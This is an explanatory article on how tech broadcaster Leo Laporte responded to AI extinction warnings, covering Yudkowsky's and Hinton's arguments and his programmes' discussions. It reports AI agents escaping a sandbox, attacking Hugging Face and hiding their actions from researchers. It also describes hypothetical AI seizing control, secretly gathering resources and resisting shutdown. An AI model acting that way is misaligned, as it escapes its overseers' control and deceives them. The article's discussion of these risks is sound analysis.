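# Leo Laporte on warnings of AI catastrophe

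## Leo Laporte, his programmes and the warnings he was answering

Leo Laporte is an American technology broadcaster, born in New York in 1956, who founded the podcast network TWiT in 2005 and hosts its best-known programmes. He made his name covering phones and laptops, but since March 2023 these programmes have also discussed whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or even end the human species. The usual term for this danger is existential risk, which covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

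Laporte is a broadcaster who explains technology to the public. He hosted radio in San Francisco from the late 1970s and co-hosted *The Screen Savers*, a cable television show about computers, from 1998 to 2004. He then spent eighteen years as radio's "Tech Guy", giving advice on consumer technology on more than 200 American stations.

### The two programmes

*This Week in Tech*, the network's flagship, has run weekly since April 2005. Laporte discusses the week's news with a changing panel of guests, usually for two and a half hours or more. The other relevant programme began in August 2009 as *This Week in Google*. According to the network's history of the show, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines*, TWiT already had one programme about Apple and another about Microsoft, but none about Google. Jeff Jarvis, a journalist and teacher of journalism, has been a co-host since the start. Paris Martineau,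 an investigative reporter, joined in October 2023, after that spring's warnings came out. Stacey Higginbotham was the third co-host until August of that year.

At the end of January 2025 the Google programme became *Intelligent Machines*. Laporte explained why in the year-end episode of 31 December 2025 (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025). He said he had realised early in the year that Google was still interesting mainly for its AI, and that "so many other companies" were doing interesting things too. He proposed the change to Jarvis and Martineau, and "they were all in". The reason he gave was editorial, that AI was where the news was, and did not involve the dangers of AI.

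The new title came from *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Laporte called in some ways the show's spiritual father. Kurzweil, an optimist, told Laporte that he still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a merger of people with AI by 2045. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but Kurzweil's definition is stricter than most and requires AI that could do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time. Each episode of the relaunched programme opens with an interview like this before the hosts turn to the news.

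The format can make it hard to tell what Laporte himself thinks. Three or more people talk at once, and TWiT advertises that its panellists "never take themselves too seriously". A remark that sounds like the programme's view may be Jarvis's or a guest's. This applies to the charge of moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the danger, which speakers on these programmes often bring against critics of technology. Software produces the transcripts, which carry a warning that they may not be word for word and sometimes put a remark under the wrong name. The transcript of episode 851 turns the Chinese AI company DeepSeek into "Deep Seq".

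### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 spread the fear of AI beyond specialists. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and reported in newspapers a week later. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it said governments should impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power,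 watermarks on AI-made material and legal liability for harm.

The letter called for much less than a halt to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. The reasons given in the letter were very broad, and were framed as questions about whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might one day replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. The first two worries have little to do with extinction, so people could sign the letter, or object to it, with quite different dangers in mind.

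Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, in a story that led with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The number of signatures had risen to 27,565 by 5 May and has since reached 31,810. The list of prominent signatories that the Future of Life Institute issued in May begins with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. It also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Gary Marcus.

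The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause or a law. According to its short introduction, people found the most severe worries hard to voice, and the organisers wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared them.

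The warning made news because of who signed it. The signatories included the heads of three leading companies building AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, Bengio and Russell also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that nobody from Meta's leadership had. In the same release Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said it was not too early "to put guardrails in place", by which he meant rules and institutions. In most talk about AI, including Laporte's, guardrails are the limits that developers put on what a model will do.

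One can take a warning from the people building AI as testimony against their own interest or as advertising, and Laporte later formed opinions on that question. Neither appeal gives much of an argument for expecting extinction. The two people most often named for having worked out such an argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, reason differently.

### Yudkowsky: people will not get the goals they train for

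Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that was studying the dangers of advanced AI long before there were chatbots. He refused to sign the pause letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but said the letter was "asking for too little". (His colleague Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, did sign.) Yudkowsky worried less about AI that competes with people than about the superintelligence that would come afterwards, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task.

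He and Soares set out the whole argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The book starts from how engineers make these systems, which it describes as "grown, not crafted". As Lawfare explains the phrase, engineers arrange billions of numbers instead of writing a language model's behaviour line by line. An automatic process then repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the output comes closer to what the training rewards. The finished system acts by a rule that nobody wrote or can simply read off the numbers.

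Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that an AI may end up with a different aim from the one its makers had in mind, because training rewards behaviour, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour while the training lasts. The book's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left their descendants with a taste for sweetness, and those descendants now make sweeteners that contain no energy. Nobody watching the ancestors eat would have guessed this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar but stranger result from AI, which they describe as "weird, strange, alien preferences" in a passage quoted by the website Prometheusroot. Making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend is called alignment, and they claim that present methods do not achieve it.

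If the system becomes far more capable than any person, more energy, material and computing power will help it achieve its goal, whatever that is. People use the same resources, and they might switch the system off or build a rival to it. A system that can outplan all of them therefore has reason to push them aside. On this account, humanity dies as a side effect, without the system hating anyone, much as animals die when engineers flood a valley for a reservoir.

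Yudkowsky will not settle for fixing problems as they appear. People in other fields learn from disasters, but he wrote in TIME that with AI they would have to succeed on "the first really critical try", because after a failure nobody would be left to try again. He thought the field would have to close the next day if anyone held it to the engineering standards of an ordinary road bridge. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, which governments should enforce even at some risk of nuclear war.

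The book concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". It sets no date, so a slow year for AI doesn't refute it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) is a little milder and calls loss of control the "default outcome". The book's account of training looks sound. Its argument is easier to challenge where it moves from goals that are somewhat off to goals so alien that no one survives them. A critic can accept that training is imprecise and still think that testing and correction will bring a system close enough to the intended goals. Yudkowsky has to reply that good behaviour from a system people can still correct is poor evidence about one they can no longer correct. That seems right, but it supports serious doubt about safety better than it supports the certainty in the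 book's title.

### Hinton: nobody knows how to control something smarter

Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "godfather of AI", did much of the early work on neural networks, the webs of simulated neurons on which today's chatbots run, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics for it in 2024. In May 2023 he resigned from Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to think about the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". According to MIT Sloan, he had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He now thought AI was very close to overtaking people and would end up far ahead.

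The switch came from a difference in how the two kinds of mind share knowledge. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, the strengths of the connections between its neurons. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies and give each one different data. When one copy learns something, it passes the change in its weights to all the others, so they learn it too. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 conversation with the New Yorker's Joshua Rothman, Hinton said that people cannot do this because every brain is wired differently, and one person's connection strengths would be useless to another. People have to rely on talking and writing instead. Hinton told the BBC that the copies were like a group of 10,000 people in which whatever one member learns, everybody knows at once (Fortune, 2023).

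Hinton uses sub-goals to explain why AI could be dangerous if it might become much smarter than people. A traveller who wants to get back to the United States must first reach an airport, so reaching the airport is a sub-goal. A useful AI system must also be able to set its own sub-goals, and one that helps with almost every task is getting more control. Hinton told Rothman that a capable system would soon work this out, and would also work out that human interference slows it down. Cutting it off from the outside world would not help, since it could talk people into doing things for it. "Nobody knows how to do that," Hinton said of designing goals that keep such a system useful and never lead it to take over.

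Like Hinton, Yudkowsky expects an AI system to seek resources and resist interference, but their arguments differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to the other. Hinton's argument does not depend on Yudkowsky's claim that training produces alien preferences. It applies even when a well-meaning owner gives the system a harmless goal. Hinton's conclusion is also weaker, since a problem that is unsolved now may still be solved, and he estimates a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI in the coming decades.

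Hinton's account of the danger has changed little since 2023, though he has more to say about remedies. He had told Rothman that he had "no advice" and that it was far too late to stop. In September 2026 he addressed a closed briefing for American senators and told reporters that Congress might have one year left to act. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that he wants independent evaluators to test models, as in drug regulation, and that he compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. By then he could also point to an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment for testing systems, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton noted that the agents had worked out how to cooperate and had hidden their actions from the researchers.

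At a lecture in Toronto in November, he returned to the question of control. He said "there are not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*), and compared human oversight of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He also said that training a system to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended, a view rather close to Yudkowsky's.

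Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, which doesn't come from a calculation that anyone could check. But Hinton's argument doesn't need an exact number, since most people would refuse to board the bus even if the chance of a crash were one in a hundred.

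In November Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, observed that people love to call Hinton a doomer, an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI is likely to bring disaster. The word fits Hinton badly, since his estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, and fits Yudkowsky much better. When Kennedy asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate mankind, he thought there was "a significant chance of that". He said that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were doing far too little to work out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

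## Laporte's reactions to the warnings of 2023

On 19 March 2023, the Sunday after OpenAI released GPT-4, Laporte promised the audience of *This Week in Tech* a discussion of "the AI apocalypse". His guests were Steven Levy, a historian of the computer industry and editor at large at Wired, and Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology podcast. TWiT's *This Week in Tech Episode 919 Transcript* (2023) shows that Laporte began with a more ordinary question, whether AI was "a parlor trick" or "the next big thing". He said that anyone who covers technology has to ask whether a new thing will change the world or go the way of 3D television.

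### "I'm not afraid of it"

Both guests thought AI was the next big thing. Levy compared it with the arrival of the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Kantrowitz pointed out that ordinary people were already using ChatGPT, whereas most had never found a practical use for cryptocurrency. But when Levy described GPT-4's leap from a mediocre to an excellent score on the law school admission test, Laporte replied that this might be an indictment of the test, since a system that can draw on the whole internet should do well on anything that tests memory. He found its writing and art mediocre, and leaned towards calling it a clever trick. Kantrowitz said that in that case there was no reason to fear it. "I'm not afraid of it," Laporte answered, adding that he thought it was "kind of junky".

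Levy told him that a year earlier the public had seen nothing close to this, and that GPT-4 was only a baseline. Chess programs had taken many years to beat the world champion, Levy said, and it was unrealistic to think that a mediocre system would not become pretty good and then very good. Laporte partly agreed. He said that early synthesiser music had sounded like a metronome, but that now it could have soul.

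His case against being afraid has a gap, because Yudkowsky and Hinton were warning about systems much more capable than GPT-4. GPT-4's faults count against their warnings only if there is reason to expect progress to stall. Laporte gave no such reason, and his synthesiser example is a reason to expect progress to continue. He was also more impressed than "junky" suggests. Earlier in the same conversation, he had described how GPT-4 explained a joke picture in which chicken nuggets formed a map of the world. He used humour as a benchmark because it depends on so much context, and he called the result "almost human" before wondering whether people's standards were too low.

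Laporte did raise the larger fear. He suggested that it might be foolish, held by people who had "watched too many science fiction movies", such as the Terminator films or *The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer takes control. But he also asked, "Or should we really worry?" Elon Musk had said he was worried, and Laporte noted that this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI.

Neither guest answered him directly. Levy remembered asking Musk, when OpenAI was new and promised to publish everything, what would happen if a Dr Evil got hold of its work. Musk had hoped that other people would build good versions to outdo the bad ones. Kantrowitz thought that too many groups were developing AI for any one company to hold it back, and that facing problems as they came might be more useful than "inciting a panic". Laporte then discussed how much ChatGPT cost to run. Kantrowitz's policy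 is sensible for most technologies, but Yudkowsky mainly argues that it fails for superintelligence, where the first serious mistake could leave no chance to correct it. The films may explain why the fear spreads easily, but they have no bearing on whether a capable system would seek control as a step towards other goals.

The discussion of machine sentience was livelier. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had become convinced that one of its chatbots was sentient, and Laporte asked whether he was Paul Revere, who warned of a real attack, or Chicken Little, who thought the sky was falling. Levy suspected that Lemoine was doing performance art. Kantrowitz, who had interviewed Lemoine, believed he was sincere and had told him that he was probably wrong but would go down in history as the first person to believe a chatbot was sentient. Laporte recalled asking Ray Kurzweil a similar question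 years before, and Kurzweil answering that if nobody can tell whether a machine is thinking, it doesn't matter. Kantrowitz felt that it should matter but couldn't explain why, and Laporte said he had reacted to Kurzweil in exactly the same way. Kurzweil's answer seems right about danger, at least, because a machine's plans can hurt people whether or not it feels anything.

Laporte also had a more practical reason for calm. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently declared its love for a New York Times columnist, but Laporte said that this "took some prodding", and that users generally had to trick a chatbot before it behaved erratically. Levy was less reassured. He said the companies had put King Kong in restraints and people were already trying to loosen them. Laporte's point fits the Bing episode, but it doesn't address a system that learns the wrong goal during training, because such a system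 wouldn't need prodding to misbehave.

The harms Laporte took most seriously that day were already happening. He worried that false text and photorealistic fakes would circulate without any sign that a machine had made them. He said he "got bit by it" himself when someone used AI tools to plagiarise an article by Kantrowitz. Laporte presented the copy to his audience as genuine, then corrected himself a couple of weeks later.

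When Levy said that people were asking Congress for laws on AI and copyright, Laporte thought it was almost certainly too early. Congress had let the internet grow before restricting it, and he hoped it would do the same with AI. But he also joked that AI was moving so fast that the country might have HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "or worse" before Congress got out of bed. This is the standard objection to waiting, and he did not reconcile it with his view that laws were premature. Because the subject was copyright, his answer is weak evidence of what he would have thought of the pause letter, which became news ten days later.

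### The pause letter and "There Is No A.I."

The available sources do not record Laporte's reaction to the letter itself. TWiT's *The Egg From Hell* (2023), the notes for the 29 March episode of *This Week in Google*, lists the New York Times report on the letter first among the stories. Only the notes survive. They list the journalist Glenn Fleishman as a guest but name no host, and they link to the Laportes' holiday photographs, so Laporte may already have been away. Jason Howell hosted on 12 April, according to TWiT's *Full throttle democracy* (2023). Anything the stand-ins said about the letter that month was their own opinion.

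Laporte returned to *This Week in Tech* on 23 April. In TWiT's *This Week in Tech Episode 924 Transcript* (2023), he said he had been hoping that AI would disappear while he was gone, and also that it wouldn't take over the earth. He accused Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, of saying outrageous things to get free publicity. Musk had just announced a rival chatbot that would supposedly stick to the truth, and Laporte thought he misunderstood how AI works, perhaps on purpose. Laporte did not connect these criticisms with the letter.

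A New Yorker essay by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, "There Is No A.I.", had caught Laporte's attention. Laporte had often disagreed with Lanier and said he could be "a little bit of a crack pot", but this essay persuaded him. Lanier argued that people should think of AI as a tool rather than a creature. He called a system like GPT-4 a form of social collaboration because it recombines text and pictures that people made. Laporte said he had been making a similar complaint for a while, that people were anthropomorphising AI and giving it too much power, "as if it somehow exists independently of the people".

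His panel mostly agreed. Mike Elgan, a technology journalist, put AI in the same category as a toaster and thought it very premature to talk about the end of civilisation. Paris Martineau, then a reporter at The Information and later Laporte's co-host, recalled that people had attributed feelings even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. When she mocked the New York Times for putting its reporter's "scary" chatbot conversation on the front page, Laporte blamed the hunt for clicks and said he thought even the Times had given in to it.

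All this is a good answer to Lemoine but a much weaker one to Yudkowsky, who expects AI to end up with preferences nothing like a person's, and who would agree that people are wrong to picture a human mind inside the machine. Even a system trained on human writing may pursue something its makers did not intend. Laporte did read out Lanier's caveat that the risk was not zero, and that mythologising the technology would make people more likely to operate it badly.

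Laporte praised Chatterbox, a kit that Elgan's son Kevin sells, with which children program their own talking assistant. He liked it because children who write the software understand how it works and so "don't mythologize it". That is surely true of Chatterbox, where every answer follows from an instruction that a child typed in, but not of a large language model, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. A child who applied the lesson of Chatterbox to GPT-4 would be too confident that somebody had decided what it would say.

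Laporte had some doubts about his own side. He said people were turning something "not so spectacular" into something terrifying, but that every time he told himself so, he then thought, "or not". During a discussion of AI being only mathematics, he said there was no strong evidence that people weren't mathematics too. Nate Lanxon, who presented a Bloomberg series on AI, had interviewed Lemoine alongside a neuroscientist, and Laporte now answered his own question from March by calling Lemoine a crackpot. But when Lanxon said there was no risk of these systems becoming sentient, Laporte asked whether they were all "just whistling past the graveyard".

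He then read a viewer's comment left under Lanxon's programme, which predicted that a sentient AI would hide its sentience from people and quietly gather resources to keep itself going. Laporte asked whether there was "even a 1% chance" that they were lying to themselves and AI was coming for them. Lanxon said that nobody could put a percentage on it, because nobody could measure the difference between 1 and 2 per cent. He did not see much risk, and thought the real concern was what people would do with such a powerful and fast-spreading technology.

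Lanxon was right about the percentages, but that justifies uncertainty rather than a low estimate. Laporte's comment also deserved a fuller reply than an answer about misuse. Without the word "sentient", it is close to the argument about sub-goals that Hinton was about to make in public, and it raised a question that Laporte's complaint about anthropomorphism could not settle.

Three days later he also returned to *This Week in Google*. In TWiT's *This Week in Google 713, Transcript* (2023), he said the show would cover Google's results, teenagers' anxiety and Twitter's blue ticks. AI came up early as a business story, when he guessed that it might have helped Google's cloud division make its first profit.

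### Hinton's resignation

On 3 May, in episode 714 of *This Week in Google*, Laporte called Hinton's departure from Google the big story of the week. He joked that a man of Hinton's age had probably cashed in his stock options, but according to TWiT's transcript he also explained that Hinton was not unhappy with Google and had left because he felt somebody needed to speak up about the risks. Stacey Higginbotham vouched for Hinton, saying that he had worked on neural networks long before they were fashionable and was one of the people who had taught her how AI worked.

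Laporte reported that Hinton thought AI would be a threat to humans, then moved straight to two of Hinton's nearer-term worries. One was that AI-made content would flood the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true. Laporte recalled that the previous Sunday on TWiT (2023), Alex Stamos, the director of Stanford's Internet Observatory, had raised the same worry ahead of the 2024 election. Jeff Jarvis objected that printing had caused the same confusion, and that the problem was people's misuse of technology and the lack of institutions to deal with it.

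Laporte did not argue, but turned to Hinton's other worry, jobs, for which he had figures. IBM was pausing or slowing hiring in back-office departments with 26,000 workers, and its chief executive could see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of them, or about 7,800, within five years. Shares in Chegg, which sells homework help, had lost nearly half their value in a day after the company said ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Jarvis was unmoved, and said that people had worried about cash machines too and that nobody could buy a set of encyclopaedias any more either. Laporte conceded the point but insisted that "disruption causes pain". Higginbotham wanted retraining and a better safety net, and the discussion stayed on what employers and governments should do for workers.

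Laporte defended Hinton's concerns that day against a more relaxed co-host, but only the concerns that did not involve losing control of AI. He left out what had changed Hinton's mind, which was how easily copies of a neural network share what they learn. Jarvis's precedents do not address that argument either, and a printing press cannot work out that human interference is slowing it down.

A little later Laporte came closer to the subject, though he didn't mention Hinton. He had loved an article about the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whom he had once interviewed. Thirty years earlier, Sacks had written that people should be very cautious before calling any artefact "mind-like", and that a theory of mind must start from the biology of living creatures, with their feelings and drives. Laporte concluded that a biological brain and a computer were very different. Sacks seemed sceptical that machines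 could think as people do, "at least as organized today", and Laporte said Sacks wasn't alone. Higginbotham found the passage interesting because scientists were then widening their idea of which animals are sentient, though animals at least have the biology that Sacks described.

Hinton also starts from the difference between brains and computers, but he thinks it gives machines their advantage. Sacks may have been right that no computer has an inner life, but Hinton could accept that and still be worried, because his argument is about what a system can do.

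Jarvis then brought up an essay by the designer Amelia Wattenberger, who disliked chatbots because an empty text box doesn't show users what the tool is for. Jarvis thought this vagueness helped to explain the alarm, since people imagined that AI could be anything and wanted to regulate everything it might become. Laporte disagreed, saying that the empty box had encouraged people to experiment and that they were going to anthropomorphise something so new "no matter what". But he immediately added that Wattenberger might be right, because programmers had used Copilot, a similar system with a narrower purpose, for a year before ChatGPT and had anthropomorphised it much less.

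Later in the programme, Laporte asked Pi, a new chatbot from Inflection AI, whether he should retire. It recommended staying active and talked about pickleball, and he concluded that the conversation wasn't really going anywhere. He had judged new technology for decades by trying it on air. This is a fair way to find out whether a product is worth using, but it can't test a warning about systems that nobody has built yet.

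### The extinction statement

The written record for the rest of the spring is thin. The notes for 10 May, TWiT's *Illegal Use of Whipped Cream* (2023), include an article on what had turned Hinton into an "AI doomer". The notes from a week later include a report of Sam Altman asking the Senate to regulate AI (TWiT, 2023). Laporte's own comments do not appear in either set of notes.

The same is true of the extinction statement, although his programmes featured it prominently twice within a week. TWiT's *Clean As a Whistle* (2023), the notes for *This Week in Google* of 31 May, the day after the statement appeared, lists "AI scientist statement" first among the headline topics. TWiT's *This Week in Google 718* lists Laporte among the hosts. The reading for the episode leaned towards reassurance. It included an article called "Why AI Scientists Are Freaking Us Out", but also "Just Calm Down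 About GPT-4 Already", another on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI's future, and Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology. The list is weak evidence of Laporte's own opinion, because his co-hosts also supplied stories, as Jarvis had done with Wattenberger's essay.

Other journalists were wondering how to cover the statement. The Columbia Journalism Review suggested that reporters might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question, even though experts disagreed about the danger. Laporte's flagship programme discussed the statement on 4 June, between a preview of Apple's developer conference and a story about virtual kidnapping. The episode notes, TWiT's *Can You Smell What Tim is Cooking?* (2023), name him as host and include an item headed "AI Makes Mistakes But Could It Destroy Us?" No transcript has been found to show how he responded.

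## Laporte on superintelligence and on the motives of those who warn of it, late 2023 to 2025

On 13 December 2023 Laporte opened *This Week in Google* by admitting that he had wrongly believed a demonstration of Gemini, Google's new AI model, which Paris Martineau had not believed. "Paris was right," he said in TWiT's *This Week in Google 746 Transcript* (2023), where he called himself "bamboozled". In the spring he had underrated GPT-4 as junky, and now he had overrated a rival because of its maker's publicity. Over the next two years he kept returning to the two questions behind this mistake: how capable these systems would become and how far to trust the people who talk about them.

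### AI as a useful tool

His guest that day was Steven Johnson, a writer who had helped Google design NotebookLM, an AI tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies. Laporte had already made something similar by loading his programming books into a customised version of ChatGPT and telling it to use nothing else. He consulted it whenever he forgot a piece of syntax, and found it "incredibly useful". He asked Johnson whether AI could also do the creative part of research, finding new connections between the notes, or whether that still took a person. Johnson called it a collaboration, in which people choose the sources and the machine gathers and summarises far faster than they could.

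By May 2024 this kind of use had changed Laporte's mind about the technology's value. In TWiT's *This Week in Tech 980 Transcript* (2024), he said that language models had first struck him as "a parlor trick" but had proved useful in a variety of ways. OpenAI had just shown GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and handle interruptions, and he kept asking his panel whether it was smarter or just faster, with a more appealing voice. Ben Parr, who writes about AI and co-founded a company that uses it, thought it was a small step towards AGI. He said nobody knew how long the rest would take, or whether transformers, the design behind both GPT and Gemini, could reach it without a new idea.

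Laporte thought this was the wrong question, because people did not agree on what AGI meant and had no objective test for it. He thought they should ask instead whether AI was useful to humans. "We should forget this AGI conversation," he said. He said it was worthy of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, "but not of the rest of us". He would rather see AI find cures for cancer or make the subway run on time, goals that people could measure and that he called "non-threatening".

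He was right that AGI is a poor unit of measurement, but the warnings don't depend on the term. Hinton's argument applies to any system capable enough to set its own sub-goals. A system's usefulness also doesn't show that it is safe. An AI that could find a cure for cancer largely by itself would have to plan a long project, obtain what it needed and work around obstacles, and those are the abilities that worry Hinton.

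### Two guests who expected AGI soon

In March 2025, Laporte interviewed two people who took talk of AGI very seriously but drew opposite conclusions from it. He spoke first to Ray Kurzweil, on 12 March. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), Laporte asked him whether the AI of 2029 would still rely on neural networks, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Kurzweil expected a "grab bag" of techniques working together, including language models.

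Laporte also asked Kurzweil where he stood on superintelligence and safety. Kurzweil called the threats "real and serious", but said people were making AI themselves and it wasn't an alien invasion. He said almost everyone would have predicted more nuclear attacks after two Japanese cities were destroyed in 1945, but there had been none in eighty years. He thought people had to train AI to reflect human reasoning and ethical ideals. Laporte then asked who should look after this, and whether governments had a role or OpenAI was a good steward. He did not ask how anyone would train AI this way, the problem Yudkowsky and Hinton consider unsolved.

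Kurzweil is optimistic mainly because he believes people will merge with AI. He expects this to make them a million times more intelligent by 2045, the moment he calls the singularity, so that there will be no contest between people and machines. Laporte told him he wanted to be around in twenty years because he was "excited about the singularity". After the interview, Laporte praised Kurzweil for being positive and for having been right about AI when many of his generation had given up on it.

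Kurzweil's record deserves some weight. By his own count, 86 per cent of the 147 predictions he made in 1999 about the year 2009 came true. That record is evidence that he can judge the pace of technology, but not that people can control it. His timetable also has a gap, because he expects AGI by 2029 but thinks AI will start to enter people's brains only in the 2030s. Laporte did not ask about the years in between, when very capable machines would exist but would not yet be part of anyone.

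Laporte was wearing a device that recorded his conversations and sent them to an AI for analysis. He told Kurzweil that the results were "somewhat trivial", but that he was building up a collection that would become "really, really valuable" as AI improved.

The next episode's guest was Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. He had just written an essay, *Keep the Future Human*. Its thesis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), is that unchecked development of autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI will almost inevitably lead to humans being replaced. The account of his conversation with Laporte comes from TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, which was written by software and edited by a person.

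Aguirre distinguished the systems people were using, which he called tool AI and which respond only when asked, from the ones companies were trying to build. Those would combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, as only humans have so far. Martineau doubted that the companies could do it. Aguirre put the chance at "nearly 100%", citing the enormous investment and steady improvement on every measure.

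Laporte asked why such a system would threaten anyone. Aguirre answered partly with the argument about sub-goals that Hinton also makes, using Stuart Russell's example of a robot that only fetches coffee but would still resist being switched off. Aguirre added that nobody can predict what these systems will do, and that one acting much faster than people would be very hard to supervise. He saw three options: not building such AI, building it under strict control, or building it without control but with human values. He said that "we know how to not build them" but that nobody knew how to do either of the others.

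Laporte compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared Nazi Germany would get it first. Aguirre replied that nobody was in that position now and that the world could easily do without these systems. At the end, Laporte said that people had held back from using the bomb because they knew it would be the end of life, and "that realization saved us".

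Laporte is much more sympathetic to the warnings here than when he advises people to forget AGI. If fear of the bomb saved the world, the people who spread that fear did something useful. The comparison is weaker as a reason to expect a good outcome, because nuclear deterrence works on leaders who are afraid to die, and a bomb doesn't resist being dismantled.

Aguirre's distinction also explains why Laporte's daily experience could not settle the matter. By September he had stopped wearing his recording gadgets, and when he looked back over his AI queries, he found that he had almost always used AI in place of a search engine. Someone who uses tool AI for such simple, directed tasks can learn a lot about whether AI is helpful but almost nothing about an autonomous system with goals of its own.

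### Whether bigger models would keep improving

On 17 September 2025, Laporte and Jarvis discussed in earnest whether present methods lead anywhere near superintelligence. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 837 transcript* (2025), Laporte introduced a Bloomberg column that called the industry's 344-billion-dollar bet on language models fragile. He began sceptically, saying that perhaps Gary Marcus had been right that the models were reaching a plateau, and hallucinations, the false statements they make with confidence, were not going to go away. He played a clip of the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li explaining that understanding the three-dimensional world is a fundamentally different problem from producing language. Jarvis then brought up slides by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

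Laporte then changed sides, countering that none of these critics worked for OpenAI and that they were "just jealous" of its success. He compared doubting the models now to telling the Wright brothers that they had flown only three feet and would never cross the Atlantic. When he objected to calling language models a dead end, both co-hosts said they had not called them that. Martineau was complaining instead that one kind of AI research was getting nearly all the money and attention.

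The Wright brothers example is a fair reminder that early limits may not last. The remark about jealousy is a bad argument, because Li's employer does not affect whether her point about the physical world is right. People use the same argument against those who warn of catastrophe.

A week later Laporte argued the case at more length. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 838 transcript* (2025), he recalled that OpenAI's early models were "hot trash", and that making them bigger had produced a sudden leap in ability. He credited part of this history to Karen Hao, a journalist whose book *Empire of AI* he had introduced on 3 September as the inside story of OpenAI (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 835 transcript* (2025)). He had also taken her criticism seriously. On 17 September he had cited her on the harm that training AI does to people, and said that society should decide whether to accept it, along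 with the energy use and the damage to the climate. Laporte concluded from Hao's history that scale had worked, whereas Jarvis and Martineau concluded that OpenAI had put too much into it.

He admitted that he was arguing "a little more strongly than I actually believe", and earlier in the episode he had said that AI was plateauing a little. His considered view was that nobody knew, LeCun included, but that the evidence so far favoured bigger models. That was a reasonable reading, and progress since then has supported it.

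Martineau replied that companies were spending the money on chatbots and business products, and drawing talent away from the research most likely to help medicine. Jarvis cited an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the industry would fall $800 billion short of the revenue it needed by 2030. Laporte compared them to the people who had asked what good it would do to put a man on the moon. He asked, what if scaling worked and the world missed a cure for cancer that was just around the corner? Later he said it would be "a mistake for us to push the pause button". He was talking about investment and competition with China, not about the pause letter. Jarvis answered that he wanted a different mix of research, not a pause.

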